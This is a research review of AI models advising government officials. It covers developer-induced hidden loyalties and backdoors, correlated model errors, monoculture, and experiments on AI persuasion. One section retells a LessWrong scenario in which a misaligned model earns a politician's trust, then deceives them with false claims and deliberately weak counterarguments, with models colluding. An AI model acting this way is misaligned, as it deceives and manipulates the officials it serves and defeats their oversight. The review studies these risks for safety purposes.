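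Dillingham and colleagues worry most about models that favour the executive branch. They think the branch has every reason to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for one that favours the branch itself. The agencies in a position to test models for hidden loyalties all belong to the executive branch, which also has a great deal of power over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, and other departments control export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company that hoped for quicker approval or a better contract might bias its model without being told to.

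Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team that answers to Congress, perhaps within a revived Office of Technology Assessment, a former congressional agency. The team would test models for broad ideological bias, backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only under a particular condition) and secret loyalties. They describe a conflict of interest but give no example of anyone tilting a government model in this way. They also point out that sharing has an advantage, because many officials use the same commercial models as the public. Outside researchers can therefore test much of what the government relies on without its permission, which they can't do with a minister's private office. But researchers can't see a department's own standing instructions, so they would miss a tilt introduced there.

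### An adviser that is right until it matters

Beth Barnes described an early version of the most alarming worry in *Risks from AI persuasion*, when GPT-3 was current. She imagined an assistant that gives good answers on everyday matters where its user knows the truth. The user comes to rely on it where they don't, reads the news through its summaries and eventually can't give it up. Barnes thought this could have large effects even if AI never became more persuasive than people. Short attempts to change people's politics do very little, while a spouse or close friend probably influences them a lot. People have only so many hours for personal conversation, which limits this second kind of persuasion, but chatbots don't have that limit. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, probably spends more time with chatbots than he could give most of his human advisers.

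Barnes had serious doubts. She thought evolution had probably made people hard to manipulate, at least in short encounters with someone they have no reason to trust, and she thought most past alarms about declining public reasoning had been wrong. She gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, but called her probabilities "very made-up numbers".

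*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, places a politician in this position and gives the model an aim of its own. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. For a long time the model gives the politician advice that turns out to be right.
2. The politician learns to trust it, even against their own judgement.
3. The model has a goal that the politician doesn't share, and one decision matters to that goal.
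4. The model misleads the politician about that decision, and the sources that might correct it also pass through AI.
5. The politician has no more reason to doubt this claim than the earlier ones, and acts on it.

In the story, the politician first dismisses the model's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, the politician's approval rating collapses, and the model spends hours helping to limit the damage. The politician concludes that the model's objections are worth listening to. Then comes the campaign described earlier, in which several sources seem to confirm the model's false claim that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The politician sensibly asks for the evidence on the other side, and the model supplies the weakest arguments available. All this takes about a month. The politician might agonise over the decision, but probably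 sees no reason to, because the model has made many surprising claims before and they were true.

The essay's best point is that believing the model, unlike believing a salesman, is usually in the politician's interest, and a politician who stops to check everything will be slower than rivals who don't. The author lists other reasons people believe things, such as repetition and the beliefs of those around them, and thinks a capable model could use nearly all of them. A habit of checking claims would be the hardest defence to get around, but the author doubts that most officials have it.

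This story depends on all four features. The trust comes from long interaction, and personalization lets the model pick the evidence that this politician finds convincing. Opacity keeps the politician from seeing that selection, and there is something to hide only because the model has a goal. The story also depends on sharing, though less obviously, because the sources that seem to confirm the claim agree only if one model, or several that cooperate, influenced them all. A think tank that used an honest rival model might have published a report in the adviser's favour.

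Its author makes the pessimistic assumptions that developers can't train the problem away, different models collude, and nobody has taken precautions. The author suggests precautions such as using rival models to catch each other's lies and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one model coordinate across a government. Even then, a politician who saw two models disagree might dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake and carry on. The author doesn't expect a model to convince anyone of something obviously false, such as that one plus one is three.

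Barnes's distinction between answers people can check and answers they can't matters here. When police in England decided to bar an Israeli team's fans from a football match, they cited an earlier visit by the team, but an AI tool had invented that visit. The truth came out, and the local police chief lost his job over it. Anyone can look up whether a football match took place, but it is much harder to establish whether an old colleague has become disloyal. Trusted human advisers have always been able to lie about such things too.

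Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on decision sabotage within major governments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists this in its review as one of the report's eight pathways to harm.

### How shared advice could improve decisions

Other people agree that AI advice will be different and think it could be much better. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, makes the case that high-quality assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people to understand fast-moving events. Their argument can be set out in the same way:

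1. Many terrible decisions come from haste, ignorance or a narrow view of the options, and few from a wish to do harm.
2. A model can ask the questions that a good adviser would ask, at any hour and for almost nothing.
3. Developers can train it to do so openly, and they can test whether it does.
4. Officials who consult it will therefore make fewer such mistakes, and officials who share it may find it easier to agree.

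The first step matters a lot to people who worry about extinction. Almost nobody in power wants an AI takeover, so if one happens, it will probably be because leaders underestimated the danger. One researcher who makes this argument would more than halve their estimate of the risk if they expected people to hold well-calibrated beliefs about it.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) describes what a good adviser would do. Its author spent a couple of days writing scenarios and the answers they hoped for, compared these with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and called the conclusions very tentative. In a high-stakes case, the ideal model asks whether the user is deciding too fast, alone or between too few options. It disagrees openly but leaves the decision to the user. The real models did worse. When an imaginary head of an AI company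 asked whether to pause development after worrying test results, they mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned how the decision was being made.

In another scenario, an aide to a US senator asks which two or three health bills to prioritise. The senator cares about what can pass and what will be popular in her state. The ideal answer picks bills on those criteria, then separately mentions that a pandemic preparedness bill could matter enormously although it wins few votes. A couple of the real models mentioned the bill's importance, but only in passing.

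If the same model made its seemingly sensible suggestion about the pandemic bill to every aide in Congress, it would slightly nudge many offices, which is what Dillingham and colleagues fear. Steering that consistent even counts as a goal in the model. Forethought would answer that the model discloses what it is doing and doesn't present the bill as meeting the senator's criteria. That is a good answer, and it means the hopeful and sinister cases differ more in whether the influence is visible than in how much influence there is.

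The strongest argument for the favourable view is that researchers can test a model in ways they cannot test a permanent secretary. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, varying the minister's party, and compare the answers, or they can score its forecasts against events. Supporters also propose trials in which one team makes a model's forecasts subtly misleading to see whether the people taking its advice notice.

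Goldhaber argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that much of the benefit comes from sharing. He imagines every government consulting AI advisers that use reliable methods and can trust one another's reasoning. Each government would then understand the dangers of a race to build superintelligent AI and know that its rivals had heard much the same advice. He thinks this could lead them to cooperate instead of competing, and compares it to the common understanding of deterrence that nuclear powers needed to avoid war. Forethought's *Design sketches* similarly expects tools for strategic awareness to do the most good if many people have them, partly because people would then know more about what others know.

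Sharing a model isn't enough for this, because two ministers who privately get the same answer from a chatbot don't know that they agree. Goldhaber also warns that the advisers might flatter each user's existing beliefs, that nobody may be able to confirm their advice is wise, and that developers have an incentive to make them play down catastrophic risks. He insists that people would stop trusting the advisers if anyone built them to recommend a particular policy.

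Some supporters want governments, opposition parties and AI companies to get such tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others. They also cite the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s to rely less on the executive branch's budget analysis. A non-partisan agency like it could use AI to inform officials or review the AI they already use. Dillingham and colleagues want something similar, although they start from suspicion rather than these supporters' hope.

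### What each side compares the model with

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what officials would do without the model. In the LessWrong story, the alternative is a loyal, longtime adviser, which is about the best counsel anyone gets. Forethought is hopeful, but it rated models poorly because it also used a high standard, comparing them with a thoughtful person of integrity. Dillingham and colleagues compare the model with one loyal only to the law, a standard that few political staff would meet. People who say that a common AI adviser is nothing new are comparing it with typical advisers, who have their usual biases.

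The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, compared AI advice with no AI in an experiment on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). Participants worked through four scenarios, each designed to bring out a known bias, such as persisting with a project because of the money already spent. One group had no AI. The others could click for AI advice, saw it automatically or saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI could reduce bias, but how well it did so depended on its design and on the bias. The participants were members of the public without staff to advise them, so the experiment provides little evidence about how AI would affect a minister with a good private office.

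The same model could help a parliament's backbenchers but harm its cabinet, because officials differ in the advice they already have. A new legislator with two aides and a dozen bills to read may have no other advice on most of them, so even a flawed model could easily be an improvement. A president deciding on war has intelligence agencies that argue with one another in writing, and replacing those arguments with a model could do great damage even if it gave better advice than any one analyst.

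### The facts in dispute

Better evidence on five matters would narrow the disagreement.

- How similar are the errors? *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three leading models' errors on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, which suggests that using several suppliers may protect a government less than it hopes. But Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed that apparent excess agreement between models can nearly disappear once the analyst allows for some questions being harder than others. A fair comparison also needs the same figure for human advisers.
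- Does a conversation persuade people more than a page with the same content? The story of the trusted adviser depends heavily on this, while a developer's tilt could work without it.
- What does tailoring do to a group of officials? It could push them apart, which would weaken the worry about false consensus, or it could make each of them easier to steer towards the same end.
- Can officials, or the people who check their work, see that advice came from a model and what shaped it? All three worries assume that they mostly can't. The favourable view needs them to be able to, at least for the decisions that matter most.
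- Do the models that officials use have goals, and would anyone find out? If they have none, the fears about developers and misaligned models lose their force, but officials could still mistake one model's error for the agreement of many colleagues.

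## Whether one model makes officials' errors more alike

Governments ask several people to judge the same question partly because they expect different people to make different mistakes. If those people all consult the same AI model, they may make more of the same mistakes. How much harm this does depends on how similar their mistakes already were, how good the model is and how much they rely on it.

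### Why a majority can beat its members

Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785, describes how a group's size affects its chance of reaching the right answer by majority vote. It applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, independently of the others. Larger groups are then more likely to reach the right verdict (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each official is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 92% in a group of eleven, and over 99% in a group of 51.

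Independence is the condition that usually fails, and a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to one another can still err together if the same witness report, training or even noisy room has influenced them all. Curveball's reports led analysts of Iraq to err together in this way, with no AI involved.

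Shared evidence also limits how accurate a large group can be. If the evidence everyone relies on is misleading in one case out of ten, even an enormous group will be wrong in about one case out of ten. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore replaced Condorcet's theorem with a more modest one, in which large groups are fallible but still more accurate than small ones.

The encyclopedia also describes a simple model of people following an opinion leader, in which each member of a group copies the leader's judgement with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Suppose the leader is an AI model that is right 80% of the time, and a thousand officials, each right 70% of the time alone, copy it 40% of the time. Each official's accuracy rises to 74%, but the majority's falls from near certainty to about 80%, because when the AI is wrong, only about 42% of officials are right and so the majority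 is wrong too.

Comparing one model with a thousand advisers who err independently makes officials' errors look more varied than they are, because no government has such advisers. A fair test has to compare the model with people whose errors already overlap.

### How many opinions a group is worth

Error correlation, written r, is how far two judges err on the same questions in the same direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. When the sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, that smaller number is

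n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of people. This is the effective number of opinions. It comes from comparing two averages. Take the variance of a judge's error, which is the typical squared size of the error once any constant slant is removed, and set it to 1. The average of m independent judges then has an error variance of 1/m. The average of n judges whose errors correlate at r has an error variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

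Twenty people whose errors correlate at 0.2 count as about 4.2 independent opinions, and at 0.77 they count as about 1.3. Adding more people soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 5 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

The formula leaves out any constant bias that everyone shares. If everyone overestimates every cost by 10%, the bias doesn't show up in the correlation, and averaging the estimates doesn't remove it.

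### Advice that helps each official and hurts the group

The following example is this report's own and uses round numbers. Many officials estimate the same quantity, such as the cost of a new benefit. Each official's own estimate has an error variance of 1, and any two officials' errors have a correlation of 0.2. They all consult the same AI model, whose error variance is also 1 and whose error is unrelated to theirs. Each official gives weight w to the model's estimate and 1 − w to their own.

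An official's final estimate then has an error variance of w² + (1 − w)². The average of a large group's estimates has an error variance of w² + 0.2(1 − w)². Averaging cancels most of the officials' own errors, leaving the part they share, but it doesn't reduce the model's error, which is the same in every estimate.

| Weight on the model | Error variance of one official | Error variance of the group's average |
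|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In this example, an official who cares only about their own accuracy should give the model half the weight, which halves their own error variance. The group's error variance is lowest when each official gives the model one sixth of the weight. At one third, it is back to what it would be if nobody had used AI, and at one half it is 50% higher. The group can therefore become less accurate without any official being lazy or gullible.

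A better model can reduce the group's error. If the model's error variance is a quarter of an official's, each official will sensibly give it 80% of the weight, and the group's error variance falls to 0.17, from 0.20 without AI. Officials' reliance on the model stops hurting the group once its error variance is down to a third of an official's, which makes it about as accurate as the average of three independent officials. Even when the model is better than that, officials give it too much weight for the group's good. In the example above, a weight of 44% would have reduced the group's error variance to 0.11.

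The effect also depends on what the model replaces. The officials' errors may correlate at 0.2 because they all read the same briefing paper. If they replace the paper with an equally good model and keep their own judgement, the variance of the group's average error stays at 0.20. If the model is better than the paper, everyone gains. But if four ministries used to rely on four different briefing papers with unrelated errors, the variance of their average error was about 0.05, and replacing all four papers with one model of the same quality raises it to 0.20. People who say that a common AI adviser only continues existing practice have the first case in mind, while their opponents are thinking of the second.

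All this applies when somebody combines the officials' views, as a cabinet or an interagency committee does. If a hundred councils each set their own budget with the model's help, nobody averages their estimates, so the accuracy of each council's estimate matters more. Every council would do better with the model, but they would also tend to misjudge their budgets in the same year, which is worse than doing so in different years if the central government has to rescue them.

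### How alike the models' errors are

Officials in one government often use models from several companies, so the example exaggerates the problem if those models make different errors. The high correlations in Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, mentioned earlier, came from three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) answering yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlations average 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro estimates that the three models together amount to about 1.3 effective opinions. The formula above gives about 1.2.

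Part of that correlation comes from the nature of the questions, so it doesn't by itself show that the three act as a single adviser. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. If two forecasters both give a candidate in a close election a 50% chance, their errors will be identical whoever wins. Even two people who knew nothing, shared no bias and wrote down independent random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would have errors that correlate at about 0.86 if half the questions resolved yes.

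The accuracy scores allow a rough correction for the unpredictability of events. On the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better), the crowd of Metaculus forecasters scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161. If nobody could have beaten the crowd, unpredictability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' errors. So the correlation of 0.77 probably reflects some shared mistakes, but fewer than the figure suggests. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the correlation doesn't measure this shared bias.

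Spiro compares the 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That range comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, which predates all of these questions. Individual people's errors on the same questions would be a much better comparison.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid this difficulty by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on Stanford's Helm benchmark, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

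Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying from several of the best suppliers may therefore give a government less variety than buying from several mediocre ones. Models sold by different companies can also make nearly identical errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

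Some of this agreement may be harmless. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equal. But a good exam question has a tempting wrong answer that clever students choose more often than careless ones, and human experts might well choose it too.

Researchers have also measured how alike models' errors are in panels of models that grade other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a mean error correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of roughly a thousand items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops, estimated that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models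 and 0.34 across families, so changing the supplier helped more than changing the prompt. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models had a lower mean correlation of 0.21 but were still worth only 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed.

These correlations range from about 0.2 to nearly 0.8, and the measures and tasks differ too much to tell which would apply to advice on pensions or sanctions. They all imply that several models provide more independent judgment than one, but much less than their number suggests.

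### Reading agreement and disagreement

A minister who receives the same recommendation from ten people has to guess how much their agreement means. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated what a minister would see from a panel of independent advisers. Competent independent advisers often disagree. If 20 of them are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side in about 61% of cases.

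How evenly advisers split also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Only the margin matters in this calculation, so a vote of 8 to 6 is exactly as strong evidence as a vote of 2 to 0.

When Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of advisers with correlated errors, the members disagreed less often and were all wrong together more often. A minister would see less disagreement and feel more confident, with less reason to be. They suggest that if advisers disagree less often than independent ones would, after allowing for easy questions and differences in ability, their errors are probably correlated. A government could test its own officials this way by comparing how often they disagreed before and after they all began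 using a chatbot.

The test has limits in politics. It works only on questions with a correct answer, and Sasahara and colleagues exclude disputes about what is fair. Officials may also agree because their minister has made clear which answer to give. A model whose answers vary with the user could produce visible disagreement among officials who have not thought independently.

### Whether the models' errors reach people

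Different models can make the same errors without passing them on to people. To look for signs that models had influenced human forecasters, Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecast shortly before the launch with its forecast a few months later. The crowd had moved towards what the models would have said, but it had also moved towards what eventually happened, as forecasters do when news comes in. Once Spiro allowed for that, no clear effect of the models remained.

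This is weak reassurance. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. The later forecast was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, and Spiro inferred the direction of influence from models that didn't exist at the time. Metaculus forecasters also track their accuracy and were far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. A junior official who has an afternoon to write a paper on an unfamiliar subject probably has more reason to defer.

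Spiro also compared the kinds of question on which people and models went wrong. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average slant in five subject areas already resembled the models' slant, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 percentage points. This is probably because models learn from what people write and pick up their errors. However, the correlation is based on only five subject areas and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT, though that change could easily be due to chance.

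If the finding holds up, it supports the view that a shared AI adviser is nothing new, since the model would mostly repeat mistakes already in circulation. But the model would then also be a poor check on those mistakes. The worked example assumed that the model's error was independent of the officials' errors. If it instead correlates with each official's error at 0.2, the same as officials' errors correlate with each other, each official still does best by giving the model half the weight. However, any weight on the model now makes the group's average less accurate. The error variance of that average is 0.2 + 0.8w², where w is the weight on the model, so it reaches 0.40 at a weight of one half, twice what it was without AI.

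### The monoculture debate

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies the same problem in hiring. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the staff that leaves both firms worse off than if neither had bought it, even though buying it is each firm's best choice whatever the other does.

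The reason is that the second firm to choose gets no fresh judgement. If the algorithm has misjudged the candidates, the second firm takes the next name on the same mistaken list. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts, which may do better to rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day than to hire its runner-up. The loss can occur in ordinary business, without a crisis or a sudden failure of the algorithm, but only when the algorithm isn't too much better than the staff. A very accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off, just as a very accurate model did in the worked example.

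Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with real CVs and simulated firms. Among the arrangements that used AI, the firms hired the weakest candidates when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired the strongest when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy made up for it. The researchers rated the candidates by hand, using only 30 CVs.

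Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about monoculture is overdone. They compare monoculture with polyculture, in which each decision-maker uses a different algorithm, and give three replies to the argument that polyculture is more accurate.

Their first reply is that the models in this literature assume that separate decision-makers err independently, and real people don't. Hiring managers everywhere tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so replacing them with one algorithm loses less variety than the theory suggests. This is right, which is why the worked example starts from a correlation of 0.2. But some loss remains, since the officials in that example still ended up worse off as a group.

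The second reply is that when every firm in a market uses the same algorithm, a firm can find good people its rivals have overlooked by gathering information the algorithm lacks. Firms will do this whenever it is profitable. Hedden and Raghavan draw on a result that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, their total success is at least half the best achievable and usually much closer to it.

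Hedden and Raghavan also argue that people can share one system and still benefit from variety if that system is an ensemble, which combines the judgements of several algorithms into a single score. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble did best, firms with separate algorithms did slightly worse, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did noticeably worse than both. The ensemble did best because every hiring decision drew on all the information, whereas each firm with a separate algorithm used only its own share. But they admit that an ensemble may be impractical to build, because somebody still has to do the separate work behind each algorithm in it.

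Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection more compelling, which is that people who share an algorithm stop exploring. Suppose one of two options is better, and everyone picks whichever has done better so far. If the better option does badly early on by chance, nobody tries it again. Separate groups that don't see one another's results are less likely to all give up on it, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that such groups identify the better option more often over a long enough period. The problem is smaller in hiring, because two firms can't employ the same person, so some firm has to try the candidates further down the list.

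One state's choice of policy doesn't stop another from making the same choice, so all fifty can adopt the same approach to homelessness and ignore the one that failed its first trial. Hedden and Raghavan say their theorem is a strong reason to favour polyculture where choices don't exclude one another. But the failure in their model comes from shared information, and governments already read one another's evaluations. If every state learned of the failed trial from the same AI model, that would speed up a process that conferences and consultants began. A few stubborn or unusual governments would also be enough to keep the neglected option in use, since even a little variety in people's choices produces a good deal of exploration.

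### Whether officials would correct the problem themselves

The reply about markets is much weaker for officials than for firms. A firm that finds an overlooked candidate keeps the benefit. When an official spends a week checking the model's figure for pension costs and finds it wrong, the savings go to the taxpayer. An official who accepts a wrong figure can point out that every colleague made the same mistake, while one who rejects the model's figure and gets it wrong has no excuse. The error may also take years to be discovered, by which time the minister and most of the staff will have left their posts.

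Politics does reward some people for finding what the government has missed. Opposition parties and journalists gain from it directly, and a rival department may gain influence. These people do for governments roughly what competitors do for firms, and they are most effective on public questions with quick results. On secret questions, they often can't see the evidence. They may also consult the same few models as the officials whose mistakes they are trying to find. Even where this rivalry works, a guarantee of at least half the best achievable result offers little reassurance for a decision about going to war.

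The ensemble is more promising for governments because they already have something like it in the National Intelligence Estimate. A cabinet secretariat could similarly combine the views of officials who use AI. In the worked example, the secretariat would average the officials' own estimates, then add the model's answer once with a weight of one sixth. The error variance would be 0.17. If each official had already mixed in the model's answer, at the weight that suited them best, the variance would be 0.30 from the same information. To get the better result, officials must write down their own view before they open the chatbot. A department could easily add this to its guidance, but it could hardly ever check whether officials had complied.

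## Whether conversation persuades more than a page

The writer of a briefing paper has to guess what the reader will object to. A chatbot can answer the official's actual objections and immediately supply any further facts the official wants. An official who gets useful answers every day may also come to trust it, like the politician in the LessWrong story. Researchers have learned a good deal about how facts contribute to persuasion, less about answering objections, and almost nothing about trust that builds up over months.

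### Conversation against static text

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared conversation directly with text. In three studies of 76,977 British adults, some participants had typed conversations about political issues with AI models instructed to change their minds. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Other participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. The researchers measured agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale.

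Conversation moved opinion further than a written message did, by 2.94 percentage points with GPT-4o and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5. The messages alone moved people by about 7 points, so conversation increased the effect by roughly half. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each participant's view on immigration or on what schools should teach. Some people read one generic message, while others had a six-turn argument with the model. A third group had a "motivational interview", a therapy technique in which the model encourages people to find their own reasons to change. Most of these approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and the arguments did no better than the generic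 message. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points, so an advantage as big as the one in the British studies would probably have shown up. But the conversations lasted a few minutes at most, and Argyle and colleagues warn that longer ones might work differently.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared conversation with reading and found that the results varied by subject. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third read cards that favoured one side of a question. The rest discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal to win them over to one side. On public policy, the model was better than the cards at strengthening people's opinions, reversing them and getting people to say they would sign a petition, but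 not clearly better at getting them to donate. On health supplements, one version of the model was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference.

That version had a goal but also instructions not to deceive anyone. Another version had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained such tactics, compared with 8.8% of the first version's, yet the two were about equally persuasive. A government that screened its chatbot for manipulative language could therefore miss a model that steered officials with ordinary arguments.

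The British and American results are consistent if the amount of information matters more than the back-and-forth. A nine-minute conversation has room for many more facts than a 200-word message. In the American experiments, the conversations mostly made the same core arguments as the single messages. The motivational interviews, in which the model offered no new information, generally persuaded people least. None of these experiments compared a conversation with an official's full briefing paper, which is usually much longer than 200 words.

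### Against skilled human persuaders

For many officials, the alternative to a chatbot is a capable person who knows how to argue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against such people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, members of the British public discussed one of ten policy proposals by text with an AI model or a person, without being told which. The median conversation in these three experiments lasted 14 minutes.

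The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

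| Persuader | Average change in opinion, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

No individual debater or member of the public was more persuasive than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

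In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude by 21.3p. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such experiments applies here too, because people give to charity anyway and the participants had at most £1 at stake, far less than a minister who changes a tax.

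Most of the effect on opinions had faded by the time the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on a new donation.

These results don't show that a chatbot would out-argue a minister's own advisers. The debaters were strangers who had to type every reply because the experiment blocked pasting. A civil servant can hand the minister a ten-page paper and then talk it through in person. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts.

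### More facts, true or false

Typing speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI still kept people talking for as many turns, but it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

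The AI was less persuasive when slowed to human speed, which cut its side of a conversation from roughly 1,900 words to 350. It could still answer objections, so this is good evidence that facts matter more than the back-and-forth. Some of the drop in persuasion may have had other causes, as people also enjoyed talking to the slower AI less.

The 2025 experiments suggest the same. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence worked best and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

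If the facts account for most of the persuasion, a long paper by the same model might persuade an official nearly as well as a conversation, provided the official read it. Interactivity would then be a smaller difference between AI and older sources than it first appears. The conversation may still help by getting people to read 1,900 words that they would have skimmed in a document. An experiment could separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the conversation by giving one group a conversation and another group a written version of the same facts.

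In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to provide facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive. The errors are probably a by-product of trying to produce as many facts as possible.

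People were very bad at noticing these errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims also left people feeling they had learned a lot, just as true ones did. An official could therefore finish a conversation feeling well informed and take several errors into the next meeting. These figures don't show whether a model makes the same false claims to different people. If it does, colleagues who use the same model could confirm one another's mistakes, but if the false claims vary, colleagues might discover them by comparing notes.

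### When the model is only asked for help

Researchers told most of the models in these experiments to persuade. An official's chatbot normally has no such instruction, and the official wants a summary or a list of options. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested both situations on American voters. Models told to argue one side moved opinions by over 10 points more than models without that instruction. The models without it had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Yet most models' answers to survey questions were close to those of strong Democrats.

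Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, also found that impressive advice may change little. Their participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI or human adviser, or with no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers (and also as more sycophantic), but donations were no different. The effects of advice to give more and advice to give less could have cancelled out, so individual decisions may have changed more than the comparison suggests.

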